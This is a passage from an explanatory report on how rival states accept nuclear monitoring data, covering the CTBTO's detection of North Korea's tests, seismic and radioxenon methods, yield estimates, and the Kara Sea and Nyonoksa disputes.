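# Technical monitoring that rival states accept: nuclear test detection, nuclear safeguards and the prospects for AI

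## What does it mean for rival states to accept the same monitoring data?

Nuclear monitoring measures what states do with nuclear explosives and nuclear material, so that other states can judge whether they are keeping their promises. Two organisations in Vienna do this on behalf of many states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect signs of nuclear explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspectors, cameras and seals to check that uranium and plutonium in civilian hands do not end up in bombs. Both organisations include governments that deeply distrust one another and do not always respond to the same measurements in the same way.

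The test-ban monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. After each test, the UN Security Council voted for sanctions, with China and Russia in favour. In 2026, however, the US government attributed a faint seismic signal of June 2020, from the area of China's Lop Nur test site, to a secret nuclear test, and China denied it. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events there, 12 seconds apart, but said that those data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

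The measurements alone may not explain the difference. North Korea announced its own tests, the first of them six days in advance, so China and Russia never had to choose between sensor data and a neighbour's denial. The 2020 events were also far smaller, and the accused state holds a veto on the Security Council.

### The two organisations

The CTBTO is still formally a Preparatory Commission for the organisation whose initials it uses. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but is not yet in force, and the full organisation will exist only once it is. *Governing the Atom Brief 7* (2024), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research institute, explains that the signatories created the interim Commission to build the verification system because they wanted the system to work from the day the treaty took effect. All 187 signatories are members,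 and they aim to take decisions by consensus.

The CTBTO is a small institution for a global task. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had 325 staff at the end of 2025, about two-thirds of them in verification work. Its 2026 budget is $139.3 million, the same as in 2025, with no increase for inflation. The staff come from about 93 countries, according to the CTBTO's *The Organization*. Members have become slower to pay. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected 84% of that year's dollar contributions, compared with 95% a year earlier.

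Most of the money and effort goes into the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 337 facilities in 89 countries. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Sixteen laboratories support them. By the end of 2025 the organisation had certified 307 facilities as meeting its technical requirements. Another followed in October 2026, at Palmer Station in Antarctica. It was the last station the United States had committed to provide, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026).

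The stations send their data to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, where analysts process them and pass both the raw data and their own results to the signatories "for their assessment". Under this mandate, CTBTO staff can report when and where an event happened and how large it was, but governments decide whether a state has broken its commitments.

The IAEA is older, larger and has stronger powers. It opened in 1957, four years after US President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN. Its two original jobs were to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to make sure that nobody diverted it to weapons. It has 2,500 staff, according to Di Sario (2026) in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*. It had 181 member states in December 2025 and a 35-country Board of Governors that meets five times a year, according to CNN's *Nuclear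 Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

Only some of those 2,500 people work on safeguards, the IAEA's checks that states use nuclear material and facilities as they have declared. The agency counted 848 safeguards staff in 2023. It has set aside about €172 million of its regular budget for safeguards in 2026, somewhat more than the CTBTO's total spending. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and maintained almost 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

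Here too, members pay late. In June 2026 the agency's director general warned that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. In *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the European Union noted that more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid.

The IAEA has a working legal right to inspect sites, which the CTBTO lacks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Unlike the CTBTO, the agency also draws its own conclusions. For 2023 it concluded that all nuclear material in 74 states had remained in peaceful use. For another 107 it concluded this only for *declared* material, which leaves open whether those states have hidden any. When the Board finds that a state has not complied, it can report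 the case to the Security Council, as it has done with Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, according to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*.

The IAEA cannot force its way into a site. In January 2026, it warned the Iranian government that without declarations and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted any nuclear material (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that attacks on the country had made normal safeguards legally untenable. In June, inspectors were still unable to visit the sites affected by the 2025 war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

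The two bodies also differ in whom they monitor. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and does not oblige them to accept full safeguards. In the IAEA, the United States, Russia and China therefore mainly review findings about other countries. The test-ban network has instruments in all three, including seismic stations at Lanzhou and Hailar in China and at Norilsk in Russia, and an infrasound station at Fairbanks in Alaska. It is probably the first place to look for evidence of whether great powers will accept being monitored themselves.

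### A test ban that is not in force

The test-ban treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that helped negotiate it and had nuclear reactors at the time. Ratification by any other state does not bring the treaty closer to taking effect. Tonga, for example, became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it is not among the 44.

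Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) records that Russia had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

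Although the treaty has not taken effect, the sensors run provisionally under arrangements with the countries that host them. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed an agreement with the Commission on their facilities, and 42 of these agreements are in force. The Commission cannot yet send an inspection team, because the treaty's parties can request an on-site inspection of a suspected explosion only after the treaty takes effect. It still practises inspections, and chose Namibia to host a large field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

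Because of the missing ratifications, the world can collect evidence of nuclear tests but can't use the treaty's procedures for settling arguments about it. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, said in the February 2026 statement on the Lop Nur signals that the treaty has mechanisms for disputed claims and for smaller explosions, but that nobody can use them yet. Both parties to that dispute are among the nine states whose ratifications are missing.

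### Three levels of acceptance

*Monitoring* is collecting measurements of what a state does. *Verification* is using those measurements, together with other evidence, to judge whether the state keeps an agreement. The *host state* is the one on whose territory an instrument or inspector works. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which it uses to check on others without their permission. In the United States, for example, an Air Force unit called AFTAC looks for nuclear explosions. *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of posts on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, classes AFTAC as an intelligence body.

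When people ask whether a rival "accepts" the monitoring, they may have any of three things in mind:

1. Accepting the data: agreeing that the instrument is genuine and that nobody has tampered with what it recorded.
2. Accepting the technical reading: agreeing with what specialists infer from the recordings, for instance that a signal came from an explosion of a certain size and not from an earthquake.
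3. Accepting the verdict: agreeing that the state in question has, or has not, broken an agreement.

Each kind of acceptance leaves different evidence. A government that uses a station's recordings year after year and never alleges forgery has in practice accepted the data. Acceptance of the technical reading is harder to see from outside. The best sign is that the government's own analysts study the same recordings and publish similar conclusions. Acceptance of a verdict shows up in votes and speeches, which are easy to find but hard to interpret, since governments vote for many reasons. China, for example, had its own reasons for wanting sanctions on a nuclear-armed neighbour, whatever the seismologists in Vienna reported.

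A state can also accept the data without accepting another state's explanation of them. Washington and Beijing could agree on every detail of the 2020 recordings and still disagree about what caused them. CTBTO staff had not offered an explanation, because the network can identify a nuclear explosion only if its yield is at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, and these events were far smaller. In Iran the problem arises earlier, because there are no new data from places inspectors cannot visit.

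A state can also reach a verdict without any shared data, by taking an ally's word. That verdict persuades people who already trusted the ally, and by definition a rival did not.

### What each side fears

A monitoring instrument shared by two rivals has to address the fears of both. The monitoring side fears forged data. The instrument may stand for years on the host's territory, where the host's engineers could replay the recording of a quiet day, move the sensor, or supply a device that always gives a reassuring result. The monitoring side therefore asks for *authentication*, the process by which it satisfies itself that the instrument and its data are genuine.

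The host fears espionage, because a sensor good enough to detect a violation will often collect other information too. A camera in a uranium plant can film the layout of the machines, and a radiation detector that proves an object is a warhead may also reveal its design. The host therefore wants *host certification*, its own assurance that the instrument reveals only what the two sides agreed to share.

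Easing one side's fear can make the other's worse. If the monitoring side builds the device and keeps it sealed, the host wonders what else is inside, but if the host builds it, the monitoring side has to trust the results.

The problem has shaped nuclear diplomacy since the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. They settled for a 1963 treaty that did not ban underground tests. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how each side relied on its own national technical means to monitor the tests the treaty did ban.

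Technical work has narrowed the problem since then. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a system under the Trilateral Initiative that let inspectors confirm that a sample had the key characteristics of weapons-grade plutonium. An "information barrier" kept the sensitive measurements from them, which did much to reassure the host. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the project's end mainly to a loss of political momentum, but how to authenticate the equipment was among the questions still open when it stopped.

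### Why share a network at all?

Shared monitoring gives even a powerful state coverage that its own intelligence lacks. The United States cannot install its own seismometer in Lanzhou, and China cannot install one in Alaska, but each receives data from the other's stations through the international data centre in Vienna. States agree to host stations because others do the same and everyone gets the same recordings. Many signatories have few or no satellites or seismic arrays, so without the shared network they would have to rely on the word of a friendly large power.

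Sharing a monitoring network is also cheaper than building one alone. The station at Palmer took years of preparation, and the team had to ship about eight tons of instruments and supplies to a place where fuel is hard to resupply. Very few governments would repeat that work in 89 countries. The CTBTO's annual budget averages about $745,000 for each of its 187 members, although rich countries pay far more than poor ones.

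The reason most relevant to acceptance is that a state can show the evidence to others. A government that accuses a rival based on secret intelligence usually cannot reveal how it knows, for fear of losing the source, so its listeners have to decide whether they trust it. IMS recordings are already available to the accuser, the accused and other states, and each can rerun the analysis. That also protects an innocent state, which gives a country under suspicion a reason to want good instruments on its soil. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in February 2013, member states had data from the network before the North Korean government announced the test.

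The large powers still keep their own means of detection, and they have good reason to do so for signals below the network's threshold. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a state sets off a bomb inside a large cavity to weaken the seismic waves. If American sensors one day detect such a test and the shared network does not, the US government will again have to ask other states to trust its own data.

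## What did the monitoring system record when North Korea tested?

At 01:30 UTC on 6 January 2016, North Korea carried out the fourth of its six nuclear tests, under a mountain at its Punggye-ri test site in the north-east of the country. About an hour later, governments that had signed the test-ban treaty could read an automatic estimate of the explosion's time, place and size. The monitoring system turns ground vibrations into that estimate in several steps, and a state that wanted to reject the result would have to find fault with at least one of them.

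### From a tremor to a bulletin

An underground explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock, producing pressure waves called P waves. These travel at several kilometres per second and reached the two nearest stations, Wonju in South Korea and Ussuriysk in Russia, in about a minute. The first automatic detection drew on 27 stations, including one as far away as La Paz in Bolivia, according to the CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016). All 27 were primary stations, which send data to Vienna continuously. The network is designed to have 50 primary stations and 120 auxiliary stations, which send recordings on request.

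Many of the most sensitive stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over an area a few hundred metres to tens of kilometres across. A distant wave reaches the sensors at different times, and the delays show which direction it came from and how steeply it rose through the Earth. Software shifts the records to remove the delays and adds them together. The signal grows while the random noise partly cancels, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the square root of the number of sensors. Sixteen sensors give a fourfold gain, as *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) notes.

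Even then, most of the recording is noise from wind, sea and traffic. To find a signal, software divides the average strength of the last second or so of ground motion by the average over about a minute. In quiet conditions the ratio stays near one. When a P wave arrives, the one-second average rises sharply while the one-minute average barely changes. Once the ratio passes a threshold, usually between 3.5 and 6 depending on the frequency band, the software logs an arrival, along with the wave's direction, its speed across the array, its amplitude and its period.

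One arrival at one station proves little, because a nearby quarry blast can also trigger a detector. Another program therefore searches for a single place and time that would explain arrivals at several stations. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (Kitov, 2026) describes how events are scored. The arrival time of the first P wave at a station adds 1.0 to the event's score. Measurements of the wave's direction and speed add 0.4 each at an array and 0.2 each at a station with a single instrument. An event enters the final bulletin only if at least three primary stations recorded it, two of them arrays with all three measurements, so the minimum score is 4.6.

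This rule excludes false events but also some real ones. Kitov matches new recordings against the recorded waveforms of earlier events in the same place, which can lower the detection threshold about tenfold using the same data. But people have to review the results, and there are few analysts to do it. After the great Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, there were so many aftershocks that analysts could not carry out their normal review.

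Governments receive three automatic lists, about one, four and six hours after an event, each based on more data than the last. Analysts then review the last list, correcting errors and adding events that the software missed, to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Only about 60% of the events in the bulletin come from the automatic list. The treaty's timetable calls for the bulletin within two days, according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. The treaty was not in force in 2006, but analysts hurried to meet this timetable after the first North Korean test and issued their bulletin on 11 October, two days after the explosion.

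### Explosion or earthquake?

The bulletin gives an event's time, place, depth and magnitude. Seismologists look at the shape of the signal to find out what kind of event it was.

In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other. This shearing produces strong S waves, which shake the ground sideways and travel more slowly than P waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so it makes strong P waves and relatively weak S waves. A high ratio of P to S, measured at high frequencies by stations in the same region, points to an explosion.

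A second way to tell an explosion from an earthquake is to compare two magnitudes. The body-wave magnitude (mb) is measured from P waves with a period of around one second. The surface-wave magnitude (Ms) is measured from slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface, with a period of about 20 seconds. An explosion has a small source and lasts a fraction of a second, so it puts little energy into surface waves. An earthquake with the same mb usually breaks a larger area over a longer time and has a higher Ms. Depth also helps distinguish the two, because nobody can place a bomb tens of kilometres down.

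These methods screen out many earthquakes but far from all. Comparing mb with Ms screens out only about 40% of events, according to *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (2025), by Ogden, Selby and colleagues at Blacknest, the seismology group of Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. The paper also lists past mistakes, including a Chinese explosion that seismologists took for an earthquake. Some shallow earthquakes on thrust faults look very much like explosions.

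Ogden and colleagues tried a fuller method on the North Korean tests. They worked out which combination of forces at the source would best reproduce the recordings, then split it into expansion, slip along a fault and a remainder. Expansion made up at least half of the result for all six tests. The result was mainly slip for five earthquakes in the region, and mainly contraction for a smaller event eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test, as expected if the cavity had collapsed. But when they analysed that smaller event in a different frequency band, the method indicated an explosion, with a fit to the recordings that they called "not unreasonable". Analysts who trust the same data could therefore disagree about a small event.

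The 2009 test also gave the CTBTO's own experts some trouble. Two days after the test, the CTBTO's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test* (2009) reported clear signs of an explosion along with simultaneous signals that looked like an earthquake's.

None of these methods can tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, because rock responds in much the same way to both. In 1993 the United States used about a kiloton of chemical explosive underground in Nevada to imitate a nuclear test. Only the products of nuclear fission can show that an explosion was nuclear. In a well-contained test the solid products stay in the rock, but some of the gas may escape.

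### The six tests

The table gives the CTBTO's figures, taken from *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) for the first three tests and from *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) and *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) for the last two. The area is the zone within which analysts were confident the explosion had happened.

| Test | Magnitude (mb) | Stations | Area | Radioxenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
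| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | 880 km² | Xenon-133 at Yellowknife, Canada, 12 days later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.52 | 61 | 265 km² | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | 181 km² | Two isotopes at Takasaki, Japan, and Ussuriysk, Russia, about eight weeks later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 77 | 214 km² | Xenon-133 at Takasaki about six weeks later; inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | Over 100 | No figure; close to the January site | None reported |
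| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | Over 100 | 109 km² | None |

Between 2006 and 2017 the network grew, from 89 seismic stations in 2006 to 130 in 2009 and 160 in early 2013. The explosions mostly grew as well, so the two effects can't be separated from the table alone. The estimated area matters because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres. Even the 2006 estimate, made with the network about 60% complete, would have fitted within that limit.

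The count for 2017 includes 131 seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station. More than 30 smaller aftershocks followed near the test site over the next eight months.

### What the xenon showed

Xenon is a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep through cracks in rock where other fission products get trapped. Four of its radioactive forms are useful for monitoring, with half-lives of about 9 hours for xenon-135, 2.2 days for xenon-133m, 5.2 days for xenon-133 and 11.8 days for xenon-131m. These half-lives are long enough for the gas to reach a distant station and short enough that it doesn't build up in the air for years.

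Nuclear power stations and factories that make medical isotopes also release radioxenon. The factories' gas is harder to distinguish from a bomb's because they irradiate their targets for only a few days. *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution* describes how this gas can have isotope ratios similar to those from an explosion.

When North Korea first tested, only ten of the planned 40 noble gas stations were running, none of them close by. CTBTO scientists used weather data to calculate where a plume from the site would go. They expected it to reach Yellowknife, in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, on 22 October, with peaks on the 23rd and 27th. The station measured raised xenon-133 on the 21st and 25th, with lower values in between. The pattern matched but came up to two days early, according to the CTBTO's *North Korea noble gas observations*. The scientists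 also found that mountain ranges along the route shaped the double peak and that a release up to two days later would have produced the same pattern, so the peaks are better evidence of the plume's route than of the release date.

They also traced the air backwards to rule out known sources nearer the station, and concluded that a one-kiloton explosion in Korea was the most realistic explanation. Because they had detected only one isotope, they could not use isotope ratios to date the gas. The CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* called the detection "consistent with" a release from the test. The organisation's later overview of the tests makes a stronger claim about the same measurement, saying that the xenon confirmed the explosion's nuclear nature. *Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection* reports that a Swedish noble gas system outside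 the network also detected xenon from the test, which provides some independent support.

When North Korea tested in 2009, the network had 22 noble gas systems, including some in China, Japan and Russia, and staff hoped for a result within days. The systems detected no gas from the test, most likely because the rock trapped it. The evidence that the test was nuclear was therefore limited to its size, its location and North Korea's own claim.

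The 2013 test produced the best evidence. The stations detected no radioactive gas from it for seven weeks. Then Takasaki, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, picked up xenon-133 and xenon-131m on 7 and 8 April, and Ussuriysk measured lower levels of both on 12 and 13 April. Xenon-133 decays faster, so the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m can be used to estimate when the fission happened. From the half-lives alone, the ratio falls by half about every nine and a half days, so it would have fallen by a factor of nearly 60 in the 55 days between the test and the Takasaki detection. A full calculation also counts the xenon that decaying iodine keeps adding. The CTBTO (2013) reported that the measured ratio fitted fission more than 50 days earlier, but its staff were still working to rule out a reactor as the source.

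In *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2014), Ringbom and colleagues then combined the ratios with wind modelling and judged that the gas probably came from the test. The combination was unlike anything in the two stations' records. They needed more than one release to explain all the samples, each of which would have let out roughly 1–10% of the xenon that a 10-kiloton explosion makes. The ratios could not show whether the bomb used plutonium or uranium, which foreign governments most wanted to know.

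Wind modelling also has weaknesses. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2018), in *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, used 51 versions of the weather to trace the xenon detected after the 2013 test back to its possible sources. Punggye-ri came out as a likely source, but so did an area near the border between China and Mongolia. The border area looked more likely when the model gave a lot of weight to samples with very little xenon, which civilian sources can easily contaminate, and the test site looked more likely when it gave them little weight. The seismic location resolves the ambiguity, since an explosion had certainly happened at Punggye-ri and nobody had recorded one near the Mongolian border.

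After the January 2016 test, the system detected only one xenon isotope, which made the source hard to identify. Five consecutive samples taken at Takasaki six weeks after the test contained raised levels of xenon-133. In *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* (2017), De Meutter and colleagues found that a release from the test site could explain the measurements, and that no single civilian source operating normally could. They calculated that any xenon-131m from the same release would have been too faint for the station to detect, so its absence wasn't evidence against the test being the source. But Takasaki had recorded six comparable peaks of xenon-133 in 2015, when there was no test. The CTBTO called the 2016 measurements "not conclusive", which seems right.

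The 2017 test, by far the largest, left no detectable gas. How much xenon escapes depends on the rock, the tunnel seals and perhaps the air pressure on the day, so even a large explosion can release very little. The CTBTO wrote in 2017 that it could classify the explosion as nuclear only once radioactivity was detected. None was, but the organisation now lists the explosion among North Korea's nuclear tests. That is surely correct, because nobody could have carried well over 100,000 tons of chemical explosive into a mountain without foreign satellites detecting it. For an explosion that large, the seismic magnitude provides much of the evidence that xenon has to provide for a small test.

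### How large were the explosions?

To turn magnitude into yield, seismologists fit a line to explosions whose size they know. A common version, for well-contained explosions in hard rock under geologically stable regions, is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons of TNT. Rearranged, Y = 10^((mb − 4.45)/0.75). For the 2006 test, (4.1 − 4.45)/0.75 is −0.47, which gives about 0.3 kilotons. For 2017, (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 is 2.2, which gives about 160 kilotons. The four tests in between come out at roughly 1.2, 4, 3.4 and 7 kilotons.

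These yield estimates are uncertain. Because the formula's slope is 0.75, adding 0.1 to the magnitude raises the estimated yield by more than a third. The CTBTO's first magnitude estimate for the 2017 test was 5.8, which implies about 63 kilotons, and the revision to 6.1 multiplied that by about two and a half. Agencies also measure magnitude differently. For the January 2016 test, the US Geological Survey gave 5.1 and South Korea's meteorological agency 4.3, according to CCAS's *China-North Korea* (2016). The formula converts those two figures into yields that differ about twelvefold, although the agencies used different scales and the formula suits only one of those scales.

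The constant 4.45 is uncertain too. Hard, wet rock passes on more of an explosion's energy than dry, porous rock, which crushes and absorbs it. Depth matters because the weight of the rock above resists the growth of the cavity, so a deeper explosion of the same yield usually makes a weaker signal. The mantle beneath a test site also affects how much the wave weakens as it travels. Explosions in Nevada gave magnitudes 0.3 to 0.4 lower than equal ones at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so using one site's formula for the other would put the yield off by a factor of about three. North Korea has never published the depth, rock properties or yield of a test, which outsiders could use to calibrate their estimates.

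Published yield estimates therefore vary. DIAS's *Irish Seismometers Record North Korea Nuclear Test* reports that the South Korean defence ministry's preliminary estimate for the 2013 test was 6–7 kilotons. The formula gives about 4. For the 2006 test, the xenon work suggested about one kiloton, and the formula gives a third of that.

Rough estimates can still be useful. North Korea announced its January 2016 test as a hydrogen bomb. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Claims Hydrogen Bomb Test* reported that the CTBTO found the explosion similar in size to the one in 2013. A few kilotons is far less than a working two-stage hydrogen bomb normally releases, and tripling the estimate would not close the gap. The shared data therefore let outsiders accept that a test had happened but doubt that it was a hydrogen bomb.

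### The test that may not have happened

Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or its decay products, although there had been no obvious explosion. The air they sampled had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, argued that a small nuclear test on 11 May was the source. Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010* reported that De Geer, an atmospheric scientist at Sweden's defence research agency, proposed two tests that spring, each with a yield of 50 to 200 tons.

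The isotopes were hard to explain without a nuclear test. Several decay quickly, so the fission had to be recent. All were either xenon or its decay products, which suggests that rock had filtered out everything else. Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, modelled the winds independently and found that a single explosion could account for the measurements, without the less plausible second explosion that De Geer had proposed.

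The difficulty with De Geer's scenarios was that no matching tremor had been found. In the formula above, 50 tons in firm contact with hard rock gives a magnitude of about 3.5, and 200 tons about 3.9, which stations near North Korea should easily detect. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing*, searched the records of a station in north-eastern China for the five days that the scenarios involved. They used the signals of known explosions as templates, a method that finds events far too small for an ordinary detector. Their search limited any explosion on those days to a very small size, well below De Geer's range. De Geer could still appeal to decoupling, but North Korea would then have to have mastered a demanding technique for a test that nobody had reason to expect.

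State of the Planet (2012) quoted Richards, one of the three seismologists, as saying, "There could be consequences to a false alarm—you could start a war."

In 2015 a Chinese and American team found a tiny seismic event near the test site, just after midnight on 12 May 2010. De Geer had taken a North Korean report of successful fusion experiments as support for a test, but 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) pointed out that state media had carried the report more than seven hours before this event. Satellite images were inconclusive. *North Korean seismic event of May 2010 likely was earthquake* (2016) reported that other seismologists had concluded the event was probably an earthquake. By 2024 researchers who believe a test took place had combined three days of data from the Russian station and found barium-140, which had already been detected in Japan.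 This makes it harder to attribute the two sets of detections to separate sources.

The seismologists probably have the stronger argument about size, but nobody has offered a convincing civilian source for the isotopes. This is the clearest case of experts accepting the same data but disagreeing about its technical interpretation. The experts did not divide along national lines. A Swede argued with Americans, and Chinese and American scientists together found the event that revived the claim. Governments had less at stake than if a great power had been accused.

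### What the Security Council accepted

The Security Council's six sanctions votes, all of them unanimous, came at very different speeds:

| Test | Resolution | Date of vote | Days after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 1718 | 14 October 2006 | 5 |
| May 2009 | 1874 | 12 June 2009 | 18 |
| February 2013 | 2094 | 7 March 2013 | 23 |
| January 2016 | 2270 | 2 March 2016 | 56 |
| September 2016 | 2321 | 30 November 2016 | 82 |
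| September 2017 | 2375 | 11 September 2017 | 8 |

The Council didn't wait for xenon evidence before voting. It voted on the first test a week before Yellowknife detected xenon, and on the third a month before Takasaki did. In March 2016 it voted nine days before the CTBTO called its findings inconclusive. Resolution 1718 expressed concern at North Korea's *claim* to have tested a weapon, so the Council could act without deciding whether the explosion was nuclear. After that resolution, any new test broke a binding Council demand, whatever the status of the test-ban treaty. The time between test and vote seems to have depended on how long the members took to agree on sanctions.

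Because North Korea announced its tests, these votes are weak evidence that China and Russia would accept the network's readings if a state denied testing. Japan, South Korea, the United States and China also had their own seismic readings, so they did not have to rely on the network's. Even Ireland's national network detected the 2013 test, about 11 minutes after the detonation.

The record does contain some better evidence for the lower levels of acceptance. In 2009, as in 2013, member states received the first automatic estimate before North Korea announced the test. The 2009 estimate came at 02:24 GMT, an hour and a half after the explosion, according to the CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009). The announcement then bore out the estimate, which could hardly have been adjusted to fit because the software had already calculated the location and magnitude.

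Russia and China contributed data and analysis as well as votes. The Russian station at Ussuriysk was the closest in the network to the 2009 test and supplied part of the xenon evidence in 2013. In January 2016 China's earthquake centre publicly described the event as a "suspected explosion", and Chinese experts later published detailed locations for both of that year's tests. Chinese specialists, whose government had good reason to distrust Washington, had therefore analysed the ground motion themselves and reached the same technical conclusion.

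## What happened when the accused state denied a nuclear test?

Unlike North Korea, which announced its tests, Russia and China have been suspected of secret nuclear activity since they signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, and both have denied breaking the ban. How much the shared recordings helped settle these disputes depended mainly on the strength of the signal and the number of stations that detected it.

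### The Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded a seismic event of about magnitude 3.5 from the direction of Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where the Soviet Union had conducted many nuclear tests. Earthquakes are rare there, and American intelligence analysts had been watching activity at the test site that month. At first they thought the event looked like an explosion near the site. Within two weeks the *Washington Times* had reported the suspicion and the US government had asked Moscow for an explanation. Russian officials replied that it was an earthquake.

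Seismologists tested the accusation by combining the arrival times from stations in several countries, which placed the epicentre beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The seismologists Richards and Kim then compared the recording with that of an earlier Soviet nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya. The 1997 event had much stronger high-frequency S waves relative to its P waves, as an earthquake does. A much smaller event followed in about the same place some four hours later, which also fits an earthquake and its aftershock.

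In November 1997 the CIA published the findings of a panel of outside experts, who concluded that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the test site.

The dispute had lasted less than three months, and Russia had not had to admit any inspectors. Much of the evidence came from stations outside Russia, so the US government didn't have to wonder whether Russia had tampered with it. University researchers, who had no reason to defend Russia, could get the data too. The signal's magnitude of 3.5 corresponds, by the formula in the previous section, to an explosion of about 50 tons in firm contact with hard rock. That is a tenth of the yield that the CTBTO now gives as its network's detection limit. Experts can settle much smaller cases than that limit suggests where several sensitive stations surround a place.

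The result did little to help the treaty in Washington, where the US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. One objection was the difficulty of verifying a ban in Russia and China, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from SWP, a German foreign-policy institute.

### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a navy missile range near Nyonoksa, a village on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose to as much as 16 times its usual level. Rosatom said its staff had been testing an engine with a radioactive power source. Foreign experts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Nobody accused Russia of testing a bomb, but the accident released radioactive material that the test-ban network's stations could detect.

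Seismic and infrasound stations in the network recorded the blast, and CTBTO staff calculated where the wind would carry the release. On 10 August the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov, in European Russia, stopped sending data to Vienna. Bilibino, in the far north-east, and Zalesovo, in Siberia, stopped on 13 August. The Russian operators reported communication problems. On 20 August Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business and that sending the data was voluntary. By then Bilibino and Zalesovo were working again and sending their backlog.

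Ryabkov had a legal point, since the treaty that would oblige Russia to send the data was not in force. It is still unclear whether anyone ordered the stations to stop. Either a fault in a shared communications link or a deliberate order could explain why stations thousands of kilometres apart stopped within three days of each other, but the timing made many people abroad suspect an order.

Any Russian attempt to hide what had happened failed. Later that month Russia's own weather service reported that it had found strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 in Severodvinsk. Nuclear fission produces these isotopes, and barium-139 has a half-life of under 90 minutes, so a reactor must have been running very recently. In October Thomas DiNanno, then a US deputy assistant secretary of state, told a UN committee that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while Russian crews were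 recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea.

In the other disputes governments argued over what the data meant, but here the host controlled whether there were any data. Other states could only notice the gap, which they did within days because every signatory receives the same feed. The gap probably damaged trust in Moscow more than a faint trace of radioactivity at Dubna would have.

### Lop Nur: the accusation and the denial

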